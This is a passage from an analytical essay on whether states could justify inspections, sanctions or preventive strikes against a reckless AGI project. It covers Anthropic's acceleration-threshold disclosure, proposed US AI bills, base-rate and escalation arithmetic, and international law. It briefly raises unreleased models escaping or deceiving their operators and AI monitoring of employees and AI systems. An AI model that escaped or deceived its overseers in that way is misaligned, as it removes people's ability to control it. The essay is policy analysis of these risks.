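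Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to tell investors about its risks. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Even with a written definition of the threshold, well-informed people disagreed about when the company had crossed it. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded on 6 November that it already had, while most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not done so by mid-July.

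The words "observe or expect" closely resemble the Commission's "actual or apprehended", and for similar reasons. Benchmarks measure finished models, so they show an acceleration only after the research behind it is over. A developer that waits for benchmark evidence may act too late, as governments did when they waited for certainty about El Fasher.

However, Anthropic expected faster research, which isn't a harm in itself. It would lead to a catastrophe only if it also produced an AI that the company could not control and the safeguards failed. The Commission's "apprehended" harm was the killing itself. Anthropic does not specify in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not describe.

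The announcement is still better evidence than a rival's accusation would be, since companies don't usually exaggerate their own dangers. But a forecast of very fast progress might appeal to investors, so Anthropic's incentives were mixed.

Meeting the threshold leads to measures that are mild compared with military action. The policy calls for Anthropic to record its critical development work and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also calls for more security research and externally reviewed risk reports. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing releases does not by itself stop a company from training new models or using them internally. It is also easy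 to reverse if the forecast is wrong, so weak evidence can justify it.

### How false alarms add up

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if truly dangerous projects are rare. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that governments suspect 1,000 projects and that 1 in 50, or 20, is truly dangerous. A test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. It will flag 18 dangerous projects and 49 safe ones, so the chance that a flagged project is dangerous is

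18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27 per cent.

A government that attacked every flagged project would be wrong nearly three times out of four. A second test of the same quality could make it wrong much less often, as long as the two tests' errors are independent. The table shows the average results.

| Rule for flagging a project | Dangerous projects flagged, out of 20 | Safe projects flagged, out of 980 | Share of flagged projects that are dangerous |
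|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Both tests are positive | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Either test is positive | 19.8 | 95.6 | 17% |

Requiring both tests to be positive removes almost all the false alarms but misses nearly four dangerous projects instead of two. Accepting a positive result on either test catches almost every dangerous project but produces nearly a hundred false alarms.

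The improvement depends heavily on the tests being independent, and real evidence often isn't. If two intelligence agencies rely on the same informant, the second agency's agreement adds very little. Before the invasion of Iraq, the claim that Saddam had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from one Iraqi defector, who had made it up. German intelligence had interviewed him, but the Americans had never questioned him directly. In the example, if the second test wrongly flags half of the 49 safe projects that the first one flagged, only about 40 per cent of the projects flagged by both tests are dangerous. A count of a project's chips and an inspection of its safeguards would probably be more independent than two estimates based on the same leaked documents.

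The result also depends on how common dangerous projects are. If 1 in 5 suspected projects were dangerous, a single positive test would be right 82 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the true proportion, and nobody can measure the tests' accuracy because there are no past AI catastrophes to try them on. Few organizations can afford to train the most advanced models, so governments would not have hundreds of cases to learn from.

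### Does irreversible harm justify weaker evidence?

It usually makes sense to wait for better evidence when a mistake can be corrected. Waiting is much more dangerous if the mistake could end human civilization, since nobody would be left to learn from it. Scher and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where regulators impose strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

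This is a good argument for strict regulation, but the nuclear comparison does little to justify attacking another country's data centre. A nuclear regulator acts under its own country's laws and can refuse a licence until the operator shows that the plant is safe, and nobody dies if it is too cautious. A state that attacks a foreign data centre has no licence to withhold, acts outside its own jurisdiction, and could kill people over a project that was safe.

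A simple calculation shows both the appeal of the argument and its main problem. Let *p* be the probability that a project is dangerous, *C* the cost of attacking a safe project, and *L* the loss from leaving a dangerous one alone. If an attack would reliably prevent the loss, attacking has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If attacking a safe project and failing to stop a dangerous one are equally bad, the probability that the project is dangerous has to exceed 50 per cent to justify an attack. If failing to stop a dangerous project is 1,000 times worse, a probability of just over 0.1 per cent is enough. In the example above, the single test misses 2 dangerous projects and clears 931 safe ones, so a project that passes still has a 0.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. That is above the lower threshold, so by this reasoning governments should attack every project,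 whether it passes or fails the test.

The same formula could justify action against a university that publishes a better training method or a factory that makes AI chips, since either might slightly raise the chance of catastrophe. Rival governments could use it against each other. Michael Doyle's standards for preventive force have a similar weakness.

The calculation goes wrong partly because it assumes that an attack would reliably stop the project and do only limited harm. An attack might only delay the project, or lead its developers to continue in secret, where nobody can inspect their work. If the target has nuclear weapons, the attack could also start a war as irreversible as the disaster it was meant to prevent. When attacking and not attacking both carry a small chance of unlimited loss, irreversibility no longer clearly favours attacking.

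Defenders of a lower threshold can answer much of this objection by accepting two limits. They could require evidence that a particular project is more dangerous than others, not just a general fear of AI. They could also require stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm if mistaken. A 2 per cent probability that a project is dangerous might justify an inspection, which would take up some of an innocent developer's time and reveal some of its secrets. But an attack at 87 per cent, the probability in the example after two independent tests, would still hit a safe project about one time in eight.

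## Authority, last resort and proportionality against an AGI project

Whether an AI project is dangerous and who should stop it are separate questions. R2P gives the duty to act first to the government on whose territory the danger arises. For AI this is the host state, where the developer works and keeps its chips. The host state is also best placed to act, because it can send inspectors, cut off the electricity or arrest the managers without breaking international law or starting a war.

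### What the host state owes

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument combines the precautionary principle with the right to life. The precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, holds that states shouldn't postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if delay could have irreversible consequences. The right to life requires governments to take active steps to protect people. If precaution is a general principle of law, as the paper contends, a government can't excuse inaction because experts disagree about the risk.

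They claim only that the risk of extinction isn't zero, not that extinction is likely. This makes the duty easy to establish but hard to apply. A government can't work out how strict its rules must be just from knowing that the risk is above zero, so a weak law might satisfy the duty as well as a strong one.

The legal basis is also weaker than Druzin and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. The World Trade Organization's appeals body declined in 1998 to decide whether it was a general principle of law, and in 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea found only a trend towards making it customary law. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty protecting the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States has ratified it but denies that the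 treaty creates duties to people outside American territory, who would make up most of the victims.

An older rule gives the duty firmer support. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Later cases turned this into a duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm across borders. A government that ignored specific warnings about a reckless AI project would probably breach that duty.

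Even a clear breach of the host state's duty would not entitle other states to attack. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, allows injured states to take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, but excludes force. The duty therefore gives other states a legal basis for complaints, lawsuits and economic pressure.

### American proposals to block models and training

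In late 2026 American politicians began to propose the powers a host state would need. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the main bills in Congress. The bipartisan SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) had described a narrower proposal, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu. Amodei published the outline of another at the end of November, but none of these proposals is law.

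| Proposal | What the government could stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu's bill, July | The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model | Only in certain emergencies |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or issue an emergency order to halt; a federal AI centre could cap how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would begin only after 18 months |
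| MONITOR Act, December | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval | The approval is for release |
| Amodei's outline, November | Risky training, and for perhaps 60 to 90 days the use of a much stronger model to build the next one | Not yet a bill |

A power to block releases would not be enough, because an unreleased model might still escape or deceive its operators. The SAFE AI Act deals with this better than the MONITOR Act, because its evaluators would test models before internal use. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's cap on the growth of capabilities would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

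The same authors regard the 18-month delay before most of the rules apply as the draft's biggest problem. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, the company would make about as much progress in that time as it used to make in three years. The emergency orders would be available almost at once, but the sponsors intend them for a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A government might not be able to show that a training run was an immediate danger until the run had finished.

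Until Congress acts, developers' promises are the main restraint on training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks companies should stop altogether, sharply criticised the two-week wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compared the earlier plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, then decided that 85 was more accurate. Two weeks is too short for a foreign government to investigate anything, but it gives the company's own staff and evaluators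 some time with a model before the company uses it to improve later ones.

### When a host is "manifestly failing"

The Summit text requires that national authorities be manifestly failing to protect their population before collective action is taken, and outsiders judge that failure by results they can see. With an AGI project, the first visible result might be the catastrophe itself, so outsiders would have to judge the host state's conduct instead.

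Under a workable version, a host government would be manifestly failing if it had received specific, credible evidence that a project was reckless, had had time to investigate, and had neither stopped the project nor let anyone else check it. A government that runs the project itself could meet this test quickly, much as a government that commits atrocities itself does under R2P. An honest government that was slow to understand a new technology would get a warning first.

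The existence of an AI law would be poor evidence of whether a host state had met its responsibility. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the bill would arguably make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. A host could pass a law like that and tell other governments it had met its responsibility.

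Whether the United States counts as failing in December 2026 depends on where governments set the standard. It has no statute of the kind these bills would create, but the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as in effect a formal version of the administration's current approach. By a lenient standard, the United States is clearly trying. Scher and colleagues regard every superintelligence project as reckless, so by their standard any government that allows one is failing. That would include the United States and China, the two states they expect to enforce the ban.

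### Who could authorize force

Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Either government would veto a Security Council resolution authorizing force against their projects, and the General Assembly could only recommend action.

The Security Council could act against a project in another country if no permanent member vetoed it. The Council has wide discretion over what counts as a threat to the peace, and in Resolution 1540 of 2004 it counted the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as one, whether or not anyone had used them. It could treat a reckless AGI project the same way. The permanent members might agree, since none of them would want a small state to build something they couldn't control. But other countries would notice that the five had approved force against an activity that two of them were pursuing on a much larger scale.

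A treaty can't fill this gap. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can impose an obligation on a state that hasn't joined it only if that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, for example, so its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons doesn't bind them. If 150 governments agreed to outlaw large training runs, a government that stayed out would not breach the agreement by allowing one.

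A treaty also can't authorise its parties to attack a state that hasn't joined it, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives UN members' Charter obligations, including the ban on force, priority over their other treaties. A treaty rule can eventually bind outsiders as customary law if nearly all states come to follow it and regard it as law. Until then, an attack on a non-party would be illegal unless the Security Council had approved it or it qualified as self-defence.

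### Can training a model be an armed attack?

Scher and colleagues base the Protective Actions in Article XII of their treaty on the right of self-defence, which exists under the UN Charter "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers think it also covers an attack that is about to begin. They usually cite a standard the American statesman Daniel Webster set out in the 1840s, after British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Under that standard, the need to act had to be "instant, overwhelming", with no time to deliberate.

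An AGI project fits the law of self-defence poorly for three reasons. First, that law deals with attacks, and a developer that trains a model uses no force against anyone and may expect the result to benefit the world. If the model later escaped the developer's control, the harm would be an accident. Second, the developer is likely to be a private company. The United States and some other governments claim a right to strike armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them, but many states reject this claim, and it has been applied to groups that were already killing people. Third, nobody can say when or whether the danger would materialize.

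Supporters of an earlier right to act reply that imminence shouldn't depend only on how soon an attack is expected. Some lawyers ask whether a state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. This test makes sense if the next step can't be undone, as might be true of building a superintelligent AI. But a government that already believes the catastrophe is coming can always see the present as its last chance. The test also assumes that someone is going to attack, which is the point in dispute.

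Past practice is mostly against preventive strikes without Security Council approval. In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which it said Saddam Hussein would use to make weapons. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. In 2004 the UN's High-level Panel accepted force against an imminent attack but said that a state with good arguments for preventive force should take them to the Council. Governments were far more divided over the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026, so the rule against such strikes may be weakening. But Israel and the United States said they were stopping a government from acquiring a weapon, and an attack on a commercial data centre would stretch self-defence considerably further.

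Covert sabotage is harder to classify. An operation that corrupts a training run without physical damage may not count as a use of force, although it would probably still violate the host's sovereignty. Governments therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to prefer sabotage to bombing. They can also carry it out without admitting it, in which case nobody can review the operation.

### Hours, days and weeks

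Whether force is a last resort depends partly on how fast the danger grows.

The draft treaty's deadlines for admitting inspectors and answering a complaint add up to about a week. In 2011 the Security Council took 19 days to move from sanctions to force against Libya, which was exceptionally quick. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council took nearly four months to authorize force. In 1950 it recommended military help for South Korea within two days, but North Korea had sent an army across a border, and the Soviet Union couldn't veto because it was boycotting the Council.

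How much these differences matter depends on the size of the cluster. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000, which the developer xAI had built by 2024, would need:

| Training compute | Time on 100,000 chips | What could happen in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 3 hours | Nothing: the 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors has not passed |
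| 10^26 FLOP | About 12 days | An inspection and an explanation, but no Council decision at the speed of Libya |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 4 months | An inspection, sanctions and possibly a Council decision |

The times are approximate, because large clusters lose some efficiency. The first row exaggerates the danger, since companies have trained many models beyond 10^24 FLOP without a disaster. If the treaty were in force, the greatest danger would come from a host that expelled the inspectors and restarted a large cluster it had already declared. Nuclear inspectors face a comparable problem, which they call breakout. A state with enough enriched uranium can make material for a bomb before anyone can respond, so they limit what the state holds beforehand. Governments could likewise limit how many chips each site may operate, so that a forbidden training run would take months.

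Governments also have more time to act before a training run than during one. A developer must first buy chips, build a data centre and secure enough electricity, which usually takes a year or more and is hard to hide. Governments that started with milder measures at that stage could meet the last-resort test without hurrying. A government that watched a project for a year without acting, then claimed there was no time for sanctions, would have a weak case. The Commission's wording might still let it act, but other states would have good reason to doubt its motives.

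A waiting period in domestic law could give foreign governments more time to respond. If the United States adopted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests, they would have that long to raise concerns about a new model before its developer used it to build a stronger one. That is enough time for an inspection and serious talks, and longer than the Security Council took to act on Libya.

### Measures short of force

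Scher and colleagues want governments to rely mainly on controlling chips and to use sanctions and inspections as support. Each available measure works only up to a certain point in a project's life.

| Measure | What it can achieve | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings, including through the new US–China hotline for AI incidents | Alerts a host that did not know about the danger | When the host knows and doesn't care |
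| Offers of security and access to AI infrastructure | Give a state less reason to build its own | When the state wants superiority, not access |
| Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment | Keep a project small or delay it | When the project has enough chips, or the country can make its own |
| Tracking chips and monitoring their use | Reveals large training runs | When smuggled or older chips escape the records, or better algorithms need far fewer of them |
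| Inspections | Show what a known site is doing | When the host expels the inspectors, or work moves to a secret site |
| Sanctions and visa bans | Raise the cost of continuing | When the project will finish before they hurt, or the economy is too large to isolate |
| An order from the host government | Stops the project at once | When the host lacks the power or the will, or runs the project itself |

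Export controls take effect slowly, so governments have to apply them early, before they know which projects are reckless. Smugglers also get some chips past them. In early December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills to strengthen the controls. But smuggling mostly weakens chip controls at the margin, because a few thousand missing chips matter much less than a country's ability to make millions of its own.

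Force can also stop working once a developer has trained a model. People can copy the model onto ordinary storage and move it to another country, so destroying the data centre may achieve nothing. Air strikes are most useful before or during training, when the evidence of danger is weakest. This makes it hard for force to be both a last resort and effective.

The two leading powers have much more time to deal with other countries than with each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest competitor would probably need a couple of years. An agreement between them to pause would therefore remove most of the urgency that might justify force against anyone else.

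### The escalation sum

Suppose that a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state would reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million lives

on average. Suppose also that the strike has a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* that more than 5 billion people could die in a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. At that scale the strike costs

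0.01 × 5 billion = 50 million lives

on average, about six times as many as it saves. It would clearly fail the Commission's reasonable prospects test. Even if the war killed 2 billion, the expected loss would be 20 million.

Different assumptions give the opposite answer. The table shows how likely a nuclear war would have to be for the strike to kill more people than it saved.

| Cut in extinction risk, in percentage points | Expected lives saved | Break-even chance of a war that kills 2 billion | Break-even chance of a war that kills 5 billion |
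|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800,000 | 0.04% | 0.016% |
| 0.1 | 8 million | 0.4% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 80 million | 4% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 800 million | 40% | 16% |

Two people can do the proportionality arithmetic correctly and still disagree about a strike, because they start from different estimates of the danger. Someone who thinks a project will probably kill everyone, and that a strike would stop it for good, can justify running a large risk of nuclear war, but someone who thinks the danger is slight can't justify even a tiny one.

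Neither of the two probabilities can be measured. The benefit depends on whether the project is dangerous, whether the strike would stop it, and whether somebody else would then build the same thing. If the project has a 2 per cent chance of being catastrophic, the strike has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, and the chance that nobody else builds the same thing is 10 per cent, the strike reduces the probability of catastrophe by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.1 percentage points. The last factor is easy to forget, but if a competitor is six months behind, destroying one project mostly delays the risk.

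The chance of a nuclear war is no easier to estimate. India bombed targets in Pakistan in May 2025, and Ukraine has repeatedly struck bases in Russia, so an attack on a nuclear power doesn't always lead to a nuclear reply. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk per attack is below 0.16 per cent would require nearly 1,900 comparable attacks without a nuclear war. There have been very few, and none was meant to stop a rival from building what might be the most powerful technology in history.

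Some philosophers would also count the people who could live in the future. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so on this view the benefit of the strike is far larger. This is a serious argument, but it would justify almost any war against almost any suspected project. Those who make it would also have to count the chance that a nuclear war would lead to extinction, or leave the survivors with governments even less able to control AI.

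Force looks much easier to justify as proportionate against a weak state that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. The chance of nuclear war could be close to zero, and the main harms would be the deaths from the strike and the damage to the rules on the use of force. This leaves mainly weaker states open to force, much as the Commission's own exclusion of the major powers did, but those states are the least likely to host the most dangerous projects.

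The proportional means criterion would still limit how a government attacked. The smallest effective operation might cut the electricity or destroy cooling equipment at a time when few staff were present. Large data centres often serve other customers too, possibly including hospitals and banks. The laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives, and it isn't obvious that a commercial training run makes a data centre one, so a government with a plausible case for using force could still have no lawful target.

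### Rivals with mixed motives

Right intention is especially hard to show because the states most able to sabotage an advanced AI project are the ones competing with it. The United States would gain commercially and militarily from the destruction of a leading Chinese project, however careful its developers were, and China would gain in the same way from the destruction of a leading American one. Even advocates of caution combine safety aims with strategic ones. Amodei wants to slow down at the most dangerous stage but also insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

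The best evidence that an attack was mainly meant to protect people would be how the attacking state treats its own AGI projects. If it stops comparable projects, or lets others inspect them, it can credibly claim to object to recklessness. If it bombs a rival's training run and carries on with a larger one, other governments should assume that it wanted the lead. The MIRI treaty has an advantage here because its limits would apply to the United States too, and its drafters admit that the United States would be giving up its lead.

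Article XII's public statement of purpose and stopping conditions would let other states compare the attack with its stated aims. It would be more useful if the government also deposited its evidence, sealed, with an impartial body before acting, so that reviewers could see what the government had known even if the target later refused to let them in. Someone other than the attacker should also decide when the danger has passed. A condition such as "inspectors have confirmed that the cluster is shut down" would set a clearer end than "the project no longer threatens us", which could go unmet for as long as the rivalry lasts. Air strikes may make such confirmation impossible, as they did in Iran.

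A rival might attack a project without caring whether it is reckless. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the risk that other governments would start a preventive war because they feared "trampling", meaning that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that AI would necessarily make such dominance possible, but a government may act on its fear anyway. It may also fail to distinguish between American companies and the American state. For example, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as an extension of American power.

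Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it would not trample its rivals even if it could. They see two obstacles:

- Power shift: a promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger. A penalty that seems large now may look trivial next to what it could gain by breaking its word.
- Type shift: intentions change. Today's leaders may be sincere, but their successors may not be, and power may corrupt the same people who made the promise.

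Public promises are therefore weak. Breaking one damages a government's reputation, but a state that dominated all the others might not care. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. An aggressive government could also easily feign restraint until it had won. More reliable measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make trampling difficult or impossible. They include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and building chips that prevent AI from having certain capabilities. Some of these would need major technical advances.

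They admit that complete reassurance is probably impossible if a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it. Real governments are much less certain. A rival may doubt that dominance is possible, or expect to catch up within a few years, so modest measures might be enough to keep it from attacking. They also point out that restraint would serve American interests, because a war with another major power would do the country enormous harm even if it won. For the same reason, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory at some points in the Cold War.

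Restraint addresses only the fear of domination. A government that believes an American company is about to lose control of its AI will not be reassured by Washington's promise of peaceful intentions, because it would need inspections to know whether the safeguards work. But a rival that fears domination can easily present its attack as a response to recklessness, and credible restraint would make that excuse harder to believe.
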